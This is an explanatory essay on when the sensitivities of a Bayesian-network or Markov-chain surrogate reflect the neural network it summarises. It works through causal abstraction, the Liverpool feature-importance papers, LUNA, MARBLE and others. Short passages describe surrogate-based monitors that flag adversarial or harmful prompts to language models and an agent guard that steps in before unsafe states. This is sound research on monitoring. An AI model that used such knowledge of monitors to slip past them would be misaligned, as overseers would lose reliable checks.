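# When a probabilistic surrogate's sensitivities can be trusted to describe the neural network it stands for

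## What it means for a surrogate's sensitivities to match the network's

A surrogate is a smaller probabilistic model that an analyst fits to a neural network's behaviour and then studies in the network's place. It is usually a Bayesian network or a Markov chain with a handful of variables, while the neural network may have thousands of neurons. Analysts use surrogates to find out which internal features matter most, to generate test inputs, and to flag inputs that look unlike the training data. Much of this work relies on sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes something in the surrogate, measures how much an answer changes, and takes the result as a fact about the neural network. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on what the analyst changed, and "sensitivity" can refer to the effects of several quite different changes.

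### Networks, Bayesian networks and Markov chains

A neural network is a function arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron typically computes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In an image classifier, the pixels enter at the first layer and the last layer gives a probability for each possible label. Training sets the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters. Once trained, the classifiers discussed here are deterministic, so the same image always produces the same activations and output.

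Even a toy network has a lot of parameters. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, trained one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to about 98% accuracy. It has roughly 227,700 parameters, nearly all of them in a single layer. The Bayesian network they fitted to it has six variables, each with two values. (They compress each layer's activations into a few numerical features and cut each feature's range into intervals, a step known as discretisation; the next section describes the procedure.)

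A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow runs to each variable from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends. Each variable has a probability table with one row for each combination of its parents' values. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) uses the example of a fire alarm with two parents, fire and tampering, so the alarm's table has four rows. The alarm sounds with probability 0.99 if there is a fire and no tampering, for example, and with probability 0.0001 if there is neither. The probability of a complete scenario is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. A scenario with a fire, no tampering, smoke, a ringing alarm, nobody leaving the building and a report of people leaving has probability .01 × .98 × .9 × .99 × .12 × .01, or about one in 95,000. Summing over scenarios then lets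 one compute the probability of some variables given others.

A Markov chain has a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, so where it goes depends only on its current state. A Bayesian network whose variables form a single line, A to B to C, has the same property, since A carries no further information about C once B is known.

People build surrogates for two main reasons. The first is to reduce computation, since methods for verifying or testing a network become computationally demanding as the number of neurons or parameters grows, and many of them handle only one input at a time. The second is to make the network easier to understand. Berthier and colleagues argue that single neurons have no clear meaning and that the features a layer has learned are the better unit of analysis. With six variables, one can ask how a given feature shifts the odds of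 a label, or work backwards from a label to the features that usually accompany it, but the surrogate leaves out nearly everything else about the network.

### A running example

Take three binary features from three successive layers: A from an early layer, B from a middle one and C from a layer near the output. The surrogate is the chain A → B → C, with these (invented) tables:

| Variable | Parent's value | Probability of 1 | Probability of 0 |
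|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | A = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | A = 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | B = 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | B = 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The probabilities here are proportions of images in a dataset. An entry of 0.9 means that 90% of the images with A = 1 also have B = 1. The network is deterministic, but the surrogate needs probabilities because images differ from one another and a binary feature leaves out most of what the layer computed.

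How often is C equal to 1? First find B:

P(B=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

P(C=1) = 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.485

Now fix A and repeat the calculation:

with A = 1: P(C=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

with A = 0: P(C=1) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

Switching A from 0 to 1 therefore raises the probability that C = 1 by 0.49. In a chain like this, the increase is the product of the effects at each step, (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.7 × 0.7.

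### Three quantities that share a name

In work on Bayesian networks, sensitivity usually means parameter sensitivity, which is how much an answer changes when one entry of a probability table changes. Laskey (1993), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks*, defines it as the partial derivative of the answer with respect to the entry, and notes that a derivative describes only small changes around the current value. In the running example, the derivative of P(C=1) with respect to the entry 0.9 is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35, so lowering that entry to 0.8 reduces P(C=1) from 0.485 to 0.45. The effect can be much larger when the question involves evidence. In the fire-alarm model, Chan and Darwiche found that raising the prior probability of tampering from .02 to .036 raises the probability of tampering, given a report of people leaving and no smoke, from .50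 to .65.

To find the surrogate's perturbation response, a different quantity, the analyst gives a variable a new value and leaves every table downstream of the change as it was. The 0.49 above is a perturbation response.

People generally care about the network's perturbation response, which can't be calculated from the tables. Measuring it requires changing the activations that make up feature A partway through a run, letting the later layers continue from there, and recording what happens to C. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state on one input with the corresponding part from another. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that some location in it holds the sum of the first two. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2,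 3) but overwrite that location with what it held when the input was (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the same procedure should work for every other pair of inputs. For the running example, one would copy the value of A from an image where it is 1 into the run of an image where it is 0.

Parameter sensitivity has no direct counterpart in the network. The entry 0.9 summarizes what all the weights between two layers do across a dataset, so nobody can adjust it directly. The nearest equivalent would be to edit those weights so that B followed A less often. This is an example of what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call a soft intervention, which replaces the rule that produces a variable, whereas a hard intervention fixes the variable's value. Parameter sensitivity is still useful for judging how far to trust the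 surrogate's own figures. If the true value of that entry were 0.8, the surrogate's response would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 instead of 0.49.

These quantities are easy to confuse. In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues set parameter sensitivity aside as unsuited to their purpose. They instead take the feature values that an image produces, shift one feature into a neighbouring interval, and measure how much the probability of the whole combination changes under the surrogate. This, they write, "reflects the ground truth of the neural networks' behaviour" on adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the network. But the measure is not a perturbation response even within the surrogate. In the running example, the combination A = 1, B = 1, C = 1 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Changing A to 0 and keeping the rest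 gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. The drop shows that the new combination is unusual, but it cannot show how C reacts to A, because C stays at 1 throughout. The paper acknowledges that its scheme does not relate the features to the network's decisions, and it leaves open whether a result verified on the Bayesian network would hold for the neural network. Later, in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, Alshareef (2023) had the Bayesian network predict labels and found that perturbing different features changed its accuracy by different amounts. That is much closer to a perturbation response, though it describes the surrogate rather than the neural network.

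### Observing a value and setting it

Observing B = 1 selects the images for which B happens to be 1, whereas setting B = 1 forces that value on every image, whatever the earlier layers computed. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal definition of setting a variable in a causal model, which is to replace the variable's rule with a constant, delete the arrows that lead into it, and leave every other rule unchanged.

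Observing B = 1 and setting B to 1 lead to different probabilities for A. Among images with B = 1, the share with A = 1 is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, because A = 1 is the usual reason for B = 1. Setting B to 1 leaves that share at 0.5, since a later layer has no influence on an earlier one. The probability that C = 1 is 0.8 in both cases. Observing and setting A also give the same result for the effect of A on C, which is why the 0.49 above could come straight from the tables.

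That agreement holds in this example because the surrogate has no variable that influences both B and C by separate routes. A direct influence of A on C would break it, and a later section works through that case. Such routes are normal in a real network, since all the features of one layer are computed from the same image and can rise and fall together across a dataset without affecting one another. A surrogate fitted to recorded activations is based only on observed values. To use its tables to predict what happens when someone sets a value, an analyst must assume that its arrows and tables describe how the network works, as well as which values tend to occur together.

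### The matching condition

The assumption can be made precise. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, ask when a detailed model and a coarse model count as causal descriptions of the same system. Their definition uses two maps. One, written τ, summarises states: here it takes the network's activations and returns the values of A, B and C. The other, ω, translates perturbations, so that each alteration of the activations corresponds to setting one or more surrogate variables. The coarse model matches the detailed one if, for every perturbation i in an agreed set,

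τ(distribution in the network under i) = distribution in the surrogate under ω(i).

In words, perturbing the network and then summarising the result gives the same distribution as summarising the network first and then perturbing the summary.

In the running example, we can measure the left-hand side by running the network on the dataset with A forced to 1, recording the proportion of runs in which C is 1, and repeating this with A forced to 0. The surrogate's values for these proportions are 0.73 and 0.24, a difference of 0.49. If the network's were 0.61 and 0.36, the difference would be only 0.25, and the surrogate would be overstating the influence of A by a factor of almost two. The full condition also requires the joint distribution of B and C to match for every perturbation in the set.

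The set includes the null perturbation, which changes nothing. In that case the condition is prediction agreement, meaning that the surrogate and network match on unperturbed inputs. Every other perturbation requires response agreement, a match in what happens after a deliberate change. Anyone who reads sensitivities off a surrogate needs response agreement.

Whether a surrogate matches the network can depend on which perturbations the analyst includes in the set. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples of exact matches would fail if the set were larger. Some changes to the detailed system also have no counterpart in the coarse one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which one coarse variable depends on two detailed variables. Setting both to "yes" fixes the coarse variable at 1, but setting only one leaves it undetermined, so the condition leaves that perturbation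 out and places no requirement on its effects. A nudge to a few neurons that moves feature A on some images but not on others would also be left out, so a surrogate could pass every test and still not predict the nudge's effects. An analyst who wants to rank all the features by their surrogate responses, however, needs every setting of the surrogate's variables to correspond to something one could do to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the term strong abstraction for a match that allows any intervention on the simpler model.

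The condition can also fail because the summary merges things that act differently. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease, so the outcome depended on which kind a diet had raised. As Rubenstein and colleagues explain, raising total cholesterol has no single effect. A feature computed from thousands of activations can have the same problem, since many different activation patterns can bring it above a threshold and they may affect later layers differently.

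Exact matches are rare in practice, so it helps to measure how badly the condition fails. Zennaro and colleagues compare the two routes by the Jensen–Shannon distance between their distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The overall error is the largest distance over all choices of which variables to set and which to observe, though the analyst may restrict the list to perturbations that matter for the purpose. Taking the largest distance is a demanding standard, because a surrogate that is right about A's effect on B but badly wrong about B's effect on C still has a large overall error.

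Whether a surrogate's sensitivities match the network's can be tested by direct experiment, which is unusual for a question about causes. Researchers can seldom set the small-scale variables of the weather, the brain or the economy at will, but Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that they can measure and manipulate those of a neural network with perfect precision. People disagree about how much of this work an analyst must do before trusting the surrogate. The most permissive view is that if a surrogate fits the network's activations well, the analyst can read the network's sensitivities off it. Others treat the surrogate's responses as hypotheses that the analyst has to check by perturbing the network itself. The strictest view is that neither a good fit nor a sample of successful checks is enough, and that an analyst should rely only on bounds guaranteed to contain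 the network's true response.

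## The view that the surrogate's sensitivities reveal the network's

The most permissive view is defended most fully in a series of works from the University of Liverpool. Berthier and colleagues worked out how to turn a trained image classifier into a Bayesian network, and Alshareef and colleagues used the Bayesian network to rank the classifier's hidden features by importance. In *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues then used such rankings to decide which features to test most thoroughly, and concluded that the weights had "revealed the network's internal decision mechanism". The ranking requires recordings of the network's activations but no experiments on the network, so if the view is right, an analyst can learn what drives a classifier's decisions with very little effort.

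### Building the Bayesian network

The analyst first chooses a few layers, runs the training images through the network and records the value of every neuron in those layers. In the small MNIST network from the previous section, the first layer alone produces 5,408 numbers per image.

The next step compresses each layer's numbers into a few features (two to five in the Liverpool experiments). The usual method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the recorded values vary most across images, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis instead finds features that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. In both methods, each feature is a weighted sum of neuron values. Neither method uses the image labels, so a feature can be selected even if the later layers don't use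 it.

The analyst then discretises each feature by dividing its range into intervals. These can have equal widths, hold equal numbers of images, or have boundaries at values where few images fall. Some versions add an outer interval at each end that contains no training images.

The analyst then draws an arrow from every feature in one chosen layer to every feature in the next. Berthier and colleagues assume these dependencies and do not test for them. The last step is to fill the probability tables by counting:

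P(feature in interval k, given parents in combination c) = (images with both) / (images with combination c)

Alshareef gives an example with three features per layer and three intervals per feature, so each table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rows. In the row where all three parents are in their first interval, the feature's probabilities of falling into its own three intervals are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.67. With three parents and ten intervals each, a table has 1,000 rows, and the 20,000 images that Alshareef and colleagues used for fitting average only 20 per row.

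Berthier and colleagues prove that the finished surrogate gives every image used to fit it a probability above zero. This holds because each image adds at least one to every count that its own combination of features uses. They use this result to build a monitor that flags any new input with probability zero as an outlier. The monitor will therefore never flag one of these images, but the proof has no bearing on what happens when someone changes a feature.

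### The case for the view

Besides that result, two features of the surrogate support the view. First, the neural network's architecture settles the direction of every arrow, because each layer computes its values from the layer before, whereas analysts who fit a Bayesian network to medical or economic data often have to guess which variables are causes and which are effects. Second, the numbers in the surrogate's tables come from the neural network's own activations, so they don't depend on expert opinion or noisy measurements. On this argument, the surrogate summarises a known mechanism, so its sensitivities should summarise the mechanism's.

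This view also has some experimental support. Berthier and colleagues used the surrogate to generate test images. They looked for feature intervals that the existing tests rarely reached, then used a solver to find the smallest change to an existing image that would move the feature into the target interval. The network gave some of the resulting images a different label from the originals, even though they looked almost the same. Most of these images came from runs that included the outer intervals, which no training image reaches. Pushing images towards unusual feature values can therefore expose real errors in the network.

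That is evidence that the features are related to the network's behaviour, but it does not show that one feature matters more than another. The solver's images often missed the target interval, and some ended up further from it than the starting image. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to approximations in the feature extraction and in the solver's description of the network. Finding an image that moves a feature by one interval in the network can be hard, even though the same change takes a single edit in the surrogate.

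### Scoring features by shifting them

The sensitivity algorithm of Alshareef and colleagues leaves the fitted tables alone and changes the samples instead:

1. Convert each training image into its list of feature intervals, and look up the probability that the Bayesian network gives to that list.
2. Choose one feature and move it to a neighbouring interval in every list, picking at random where there are two neighbours. Leave all the other features as they were.
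3. Look up the probabilities of the altered lists.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. This is the feature's score.
5. Repeat for each feature, then convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.

The running example is small enough to calculate in full. Each feature has two values, so a shift always switches it to the other one. If the images occur in the proportions that the tables predict, shifting A changes an image's probability by 0.260 on average, shifting B changes it by 0.270, and shifting C changes it by 0.258. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. The surrogate's perturbation responses differ much more than these weights do. C responds by 0.49 to a change in A, as before, and by 0.70 to a change in B.

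The random choice of neighbour seems to have little effect on the scores, since the distances were consistent when Alshareef repeated the shifts 10, 20 and 30 times per image. But the scores do depend on how distance is measured.

### The choice of distance

Alshareef and colleagues publish scores for six features, two from each of three layers, under ten distance measures. The table below gives the scores under six of those measures. Features 1a and 1b come from the first layer, 2a and 2b from the second, and 3a and 3b from the third.

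| Feature | Sum of changes (L1) | Root of summed squares (L2) | Largest change (L∞) | Jensen–Shannon | Correlation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 150 | 0.726 | 0.00956 | 0.224 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| 1b | 340 | 1.18 | 0.00989 | 0.353 | 0.448 | 0.361 |
| 2a | 325 | 1.09 | 0.00946 | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.267 |
| 2b | 360 | 1.16 | 0.0103 | 0.393 | 0.395 | 0.323 |
| 3a | 276 | 0.880 | 0.00889 | 0.258 | 0.170 | 0.137 |
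| 3b | 315 | 1.07 | 0.00960 | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.264 |

Feature 1b comes first on three of these measures (L2, correlation and cosine) and 2b on the other three. Across all ten, 1b comes first on six and 2b on four, but the four extra measures add no information about the order. The mean absolute error is L1 divided by the number of samples, and the other three are rescaled versions of L2 or its square, so they always rank the features as L1 or L2 does. Last place is more consistent, with 1a there on every measure except L∞.

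In Alshareef's figures for a larger, nine-feature surrogate of an MNIST classifier, L1, Jensen–Shannon and correlation distance each rank a different feature first. The method does not specify which distance corresponds to influence on the network's decisions.

Converting the scores to weights adds another arbitrary choice. The 2022 paper uses a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With correlation distance, 1b gets a weight of 0.192 and 2b gets 0.182, while the lowest weight is 0.141. Equal weights would be 0.167. 1b's score is more than three times 1a's, but its weight is only about 1.4 times as large.

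A softmax depends on the differences between scores, so it is sensitive to their scale. In the L1 column, 2b scores 20 higher than 1b, so a softmax would give 2b about 485 million times the weight of 1b and leave almost nothing for the other five features. In the L∞ column, it would give all six features weights between 0.1665 and 0.1668. The same surrogate and the same shifts can therefore support the conclusion that only one feature matters or that all six are equally important.

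Alshareef's thesis replaces the softmax with a ratio, dividing each score by the sum of the scores, which removes the problem of scale. The ratio would give 1b and 2b weights of 0.248 and 0.219 under correlation distance, though the thesis's worked example still shows the softmax figures of 0.192 and 0.182.

These choices matter because the weights direct safety testing. Alshareef and colleagues start from a measure called feature coverage, the share of feature intervals that a set of test images reaches often enough. Their weighted version gives more weight to intervals of important features, and their test generator targets the unreached intervals with the highest weights. Setting priorities this way is sensible because a tester has to decide what to leave out. In 254 of 256 runs with the unweighted measures, 100 rounds of test generation failed to reach full coverage.

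The paper reports a run with each method for one surrogate of a clothing-image classifier. Without weights, the generator reached two new intervals and coverage rose from 0.810 to 0.841. With weights, it reached three and coverage rose from 0.841 to 0.896. The surrogate has 63 intervals, so with equal weighting each would contribute 1/63, or 0.0159. Two of the three intervals reached with weights added exactly that amount, so they belonged to a feature of average importance. In any case, the higher coverage can't confirm that the weights are right, because the paper uses them to calculate coverage.

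### Detecting attacks

The main experimental evidence for the surrogate comes from adversarial attacks. Alshareef and colleagues trained one classifier on MNIST (99.38% accuracy) and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (81.00% accuracy). For each classifier, they built several surrogates using three features from each of three layers and five or ten intervals per feature. Some variants also included the outer intervals.

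They then attacked both classifiers in six ways: the fast gradient sign method, two versions of projected gradient descent, two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and DeepFool. All six make only small changes to an image's pixels, and each produced 10,000 altered images per classifier. The researchers compared the probabilities each surrogate gave to the clean images with those it gave to the altered ones.

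The three distances they plot in the main results detected a shift for every attack except the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which some surrogates missed. The method of feature extraction made no noticeable difference, but the discretisation did. On CIFAR-10, for example, the L2 distance detected the shift when the surrogate used five intervals of equal width. Alshareef and colleagues conclude that comparing probabilities in this way can detect a shift, and that the surrogate is useful for finding important features and adversarial examples.

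The first conclusion has reasonable support. Nine features are a tiny fraction of what these classifiers compute, so it was far from obvious that they would register changes designed to be small. The second conclusion does not follow. To score an attacked image, the researchers ran it through the real network and converted the resulting activations into feature intervals. A shift in the probabilities shows that the attack produced combinations of features that are more or less common than before, but not which feature caused the label to change. The experiment also made no use of the importance weights.

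The Carlini–Wagner exceptions count against the stronger reading. These attacks search for very small changes that still alter the label. Even when a surrogate's probabilities barely move under such an attack, the network's decisions can change a great deal. The experiment also compares whole datasets, so it doesn't establish how reliably the method would detect a single attacked image or how often it would mistake harmless noise for an attack.

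Alshareef and colleagues claim that the analysis reflects the network's true behaviour, but later in the same paper they write that using the surrogate to assess a network's reliability would probably require "a quantification of the error, or the loss of information". Alshareef's thesis repeats the remark among its suggestions for future work, so the error was still unmeasured when the series ended. Because the error is the gap between the surrogate's behaviour and the network's, it is hard to see how their original claim could be secure without that measurement.

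### Unusual features and influential features

The deeper objection is the one from the previous section, that the score measures how unusual a shifted combination is. The factorisation of a Bayesian network shows how far that can be from a feature's influence on the output. Changing a feature f to f′ while holding everything else fixed multiplies the probability of the whole combination by

[P(f′ | parents) / P(f | parents)] × [P(children | f′) / P(children | f)],

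where the second bracket also takes the children's other parents as given. Every other table contributes the same factor before and after the shift, so it cancels out.

The first bracket depends on how well earlier features predict this one, and only the second depends on what the feature affects. The 2022 surrogate contains no variable for the label, so features in the last chosen layer have no children. Their scores therefore come entirely from the first bracket, even though these features are closest to the decision.

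Suppose the running example has a fourth feature, D, in the same layer as B. D has the same value as A in 95% of images, whichever value A takes, and nothing depends on D. An image with all four features at 1 has probability 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.342. Shifting D reduces the probability to 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018, while shifting C reduces it only to 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.0855. For this image, D looks more important than C, even though changing D would affect nothing else.

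The opposite error can also occur. Suppose the network's label depends entirely on a feature E in the last layer, and E is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the earlier features are. Shifting E leaves every probability in the surrogate unchanged, so E scores zero under all ten distances, and a tester who followed the weights would rank it last.

A defender could answer that these cases are extreme, and that in a trained network the features later layers rely on will usually score well. This is partly right, because when children normally follow a parent closely, shifting the parent while holding the children fixed produces an unlikely combination, and the score then reflects some real dependence. But it mixes that dependence with predictability in proportions that differ from feature to feature, and the two can't be separated from the score alone.

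### Counting changed labels

Alshareef's thesis responds by adding a variable for the label to the surrogate, with its own probability table, so that the Bayesian network can classify images. The table can depend on only the features from the deepest chosen layer or on all the features. Adding the label lets the thesis define a feature's importance by its effect on the surrogate's decisions. It shifts one feature in each test image, counts how many images the surrogate then labels differently, and scales the counts so that they add up to 1.

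These label-change weights separate the features more clearly. In a six-feature surrogate of the MNIST classifier, they range from 0.067 for a feature from the earliest layer to 0.247 for one from the deepest. For CIFAR-10 the range is narrower, from 0.133 to 0.208. Alshareef takes the differences between features as support for the earlier distance-based weights. The support is weak because almost any set of features would differ in how many labels they change, whether or not the distance-based weights ranked them correctly.

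The thesis also uses the label-change weights to choose among the distances. It ranks the features by these weights and by the weights from each distance, and keeps a distance if the two rankings match. In its example, five of the ten distances match: L2, three of the rescaled versions of L2, and correlation distance. Four of the five are forms of L2, so only two of the matches are independent. The procedure gives a reason to prefer one distance to another, which the 2022 paper lacked, but that reason is based on the surrogate's decisions. The thesis never shifts a feature inside the neural network and counts how many of the network's labels change, so the two sets of weights can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network.

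The label-change weights can also miss the influence of early features. When Alshareef connected the label only to the deepest features, shifting an earlier feature changed no labels, and in one example accuracy stayed at 73.9%. This happens because the method holds the later features at their recorded values. In the running example, if C were the label, shifting A while holding B fixed could not change the prediction, even though A's perturbation response is 0.49.

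Connecting the label to every feature gives early features non-zero weights, but these weights are hard to interpret. In the classifiers the thesis considers, an early layer can affect the label only through the layers after it, so a direct arrow from an early feature to the label has no counterpart in the network. The arrow can still help prediction, because the few features kept from the later layers omit a lot of information, some of which an early feature may supply. The weight then reflects what the other features omit as much as it reflects the early feature's influence. A later section explains a similar difficulty with another of the Liverpool analyses, which refits the tables after each shift and finds no effects between distant layers.

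### Markov chains for language models and agents

Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, apply the same approach to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The models' internal states form a sequence, so a Markov chain is a natural surrogate. The researchers build one much as the Liverpool group builds a Bayesian network. For Llama-7b, an open language model, the layers they record hold 131,072 numbers for each token. They reduce these with principal component analysis, divide the reduced space into a grid or clusters, and treat each region as a state. They calculate the probability of moving from one state to another by dividing the number of times the model made that move by the number of times it left the first state. They also build hidden Markov models, in which the regions are signs of underlying states that are not observed directly.

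*LUNA* then gives each state a score. To detect false answers, for example, it uses the average truthfulness of the answers whose activations fell in that state's region. A new answer that passes through low-scoring states is suspect. To detect unfamiliar inputs, it can use the probability of a transition as the score, since a rare transition suggests that the input is unlike the training data.

Song and colleagues tested the framework on three language models and seven datasets, with 180 combinations of settings. At best, it detected adversarial attacks with an area under the ROC curve of 83%, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal input 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Performance depended heavily on how they reduced the activations and divided them into states, much as discretisation affected the Liverpool results.

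*LUNA* also has a quality measure called sensitivity, which differs from the kinds discussed so far. It measures whether small changes in the activations move the model into a different state of the Markov chain. This tests how stable the partition is, but gives little information about how the language model's output would respond to those changes.

ReGA, a later system, builds its states from directions in a language model's activations that track safety-related concepts, and uses the resulting surrogate to separate harmful prompts and conversations from harmless ones. Choosing directions this way avoids one weakness of principal components, which can vary a lot without being relevant to the question being studied. Like *LUNA*, though, ReGA judges what is happening in the language model. Neither system has to predict what would happen if someone altered a state, so both could work well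 as detectors even if their surrogates misrepresented the network's causal structure.

ProbGuard applies the idea to agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or controlling a device. Its states describe the agent's situation and behaviour instead of its activations. It learns the transition probabilities from records of past runs, calculates the chance that the agent will reach an unsafe state, and steps in if that chance is too high. This forecast needs the chain to match how the agent behaves when left alone. Records of undisturbed runs alone cannot show whether stepping in will keep the agent safe, because that depends on how the agent responds to a change.

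## The view that sensitivities must be checked by perturbing the network itself

Researchers fitted the Liverpool surrogates and the Markov chains in *LUNA* to recordings of unperturbed networks, so the data contain no case in which someone changed a feature without changing anything before it. On this view, a sensitivity calculated from the surrogate therefore predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The prediction can help an analyst decide which experiments to run first, but only perturbing the network will show whether it is right.

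Two different networks could produce the tables in the running example. In one, the middle layer computes B from A. In the other, it computes B from different early activations that happen to be high in the same images as A. Both networks would yield the same surrogate and the same predicted response of 0.49, but in the second, forcing A to a new value would leave B and C unchanged. Recording more images would not distinguish the two networks, because the same proportions would appear in both.

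Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, deliberately produced a failure of this kind by training a transcoder to copy a function that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder is a layer of features trained to reproduce another layer's output from that layer's input, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. On varied data, the transcoder learned the correct rule. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, recur in about 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned a feature that responds to that input and writes all three 1s at once.

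Suppose, with invented constants, that this feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. On the repeated input it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first number drops to 0.9, it gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, but the true answer is 0.9, 1, 1. The copy's output is right at the original input but changes incorrectly when the input changes. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and the example is tiny, but it shows that ordinary training can lead to this error even when nothing is wrong with the data.

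### A surrogate built from perturbations

One remedy is to include perturbations in the data used to build the surrogate. Du, Li and colleagues (2020) did this in *Marble* for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. After each word of a sentence, the network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on all the words so far, and produces an output. The same word can therefore have different effects in different sentences.

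The quantity they want is pointwise robustness, the probability that the output stays the same when a random replacement takes the place of one element. The user specifies how likely each replacement is. If μ(x, x′) is the probability of replacing x with x′, then

robustness at x = sum of μ(x, x′) over every x′ that leaves the output unchanged.

In their example, a film-review classifier is given the sentence "I really like that movie". The word "that" can become "the", "that" or "this", each with probability 1/3. The output is 1, for a positive review, after "that" or "this" but 0 after "the", so the robustness at that position is 2/3. This is the zero-step version, which uses the output immediately after the replaced word. The k-step version uses the output k words later.

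Robustness defined this way is a perturbation response of the network itself, and anyone can estimate it by trying replacements and running the network. Doing so for every word of every new sentence takes too long for real-time use, so Du and colleagues take the measurements in advance and store them in a surrogate. They use a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain whose moves also depend on an input, in this case the next word. The procedure is as follows:

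1. Run the training sentences through the network and record each hidden state and output.
2. At each word, try a sample of replacements and record how often each output appears.
3. Put words with similar meanings into groups, and put all the hidden states into a single abstract state.
4. Count the moves between abstract states for each word group, to get the probabilities of moving.
5. Label each pair of abstract state and word group with the average of the results measured there in step 2.
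6. Wherever the individual results lie too far from their average, split the abstract state in two and go back to step 4.

Du and colleagues work through an example of a split in which three hidden states share an abstract state. When the next word is "the", "that" or "this", replacements give output 1 with probability 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The label is the average, 5/9. The mean squared distance between the individual distributions and the average one is 4/81, or 0.049, which exceeds the example's limit of 1/27, or 0.037. A clustering algorithm groups the first two hidden states and separates the third, and a classifier then finds a boundary between the two groups in the space of hidden states. The new labels, 2/3 and 1/3, match the measurements exactly. Du and colleagues prove that a split never increases the overall error, and the loop must end because the number of recorded hidden states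 is finite.

MARBLE forms states by grouping hidden states from which the network responds similarly, whereas the Liverpool method cuts each feature's range according to where the activations lie. MARBLE's grouping directly addresses the cholesterol problem, in which a summary merges things that act differently.

However, the perturbation data affect only the labels and the splits. The probabilities of moving between abstract states still come from undisturbed sentences. A zero-step estimate needs only a label, but a k-step estimate multiplies the probabilities along each possible path and then applies the label of the state where the path ends, so it depends partly on undisturbed behaviour. The published experiments test zero-step estimates, and Du and colleagues leave the effect of k to future work.

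### How well MARBLE predicts new responses

Du and colleagues tested the method on six networks. They trained two common recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU, on each of three tasks: sorting news titles by topic, detecting toxic comments, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The networks' accuracy ranged from 83% to 93%. For replacements, they used near-synonyms, chosen by the similarity of the words' numerical representations.

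The results below are for the three LSTM networks. The ranges cover different settings of the method, and the times are averages.

| Task | Abstract states | Squared error on new text | Moves missing from surrogate | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 447–1,158 | 0.04–0.07 | 33–45% | 0.03 s |
| Toxic comments | 973–3,577 | 0.01 | 8–14% | 0.24 s |
| Film reviews | 3,541–13,494 | 0.02–0.03 | 17–25% | 1.07 s |

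The error measures how far the surrogate's output probabilities are from those found by sampling replacements in the network. With two outputs, a squared error of 0.01 means each probability is typically off by about 0.07, and 0.03 means about 0.12. That is accurate enough to separate a fragile word from a robust one, but too coarse to rank words of similar robustness. When the researchers split states at random instead of by response, the surrogates needed about three to six times as many states and their errors were generally larger.

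The missing moves are a bigger worry, because a third or more of the moves between states in new news titles had never occurred in the training data. The method assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones, which may not hold well for short, varied texts. Coarser surrogates missed fewer moves but had slightly larger errors. The surrogates are also large, with about 110,000 to 4 million moves in the published results, so MARBLE is a fast lookup device but gives little of the understanding expected from a six-variable Bayesian network.

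MARBLE's main advantage is speed. On the news titles it took 0.03 seconds per input, while POPQORN, a program that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the change needed to alter a recurrent network's output, took 52.8 minutes. POPQORN finished only 42 of the test sentences, with a time limit of 12 hours, and could not handle the networks for the other two tasks. The ratio of roughly 100,000 to 1 somewhat overstates MARBLE's advantage, because POPQORN's answer comes with a guarantee and the 0.03 seconds excludes the time needed to build the surrogate. Refinement alone took one to two minutes for the news titles and up to 47 minutes for the film reviews.

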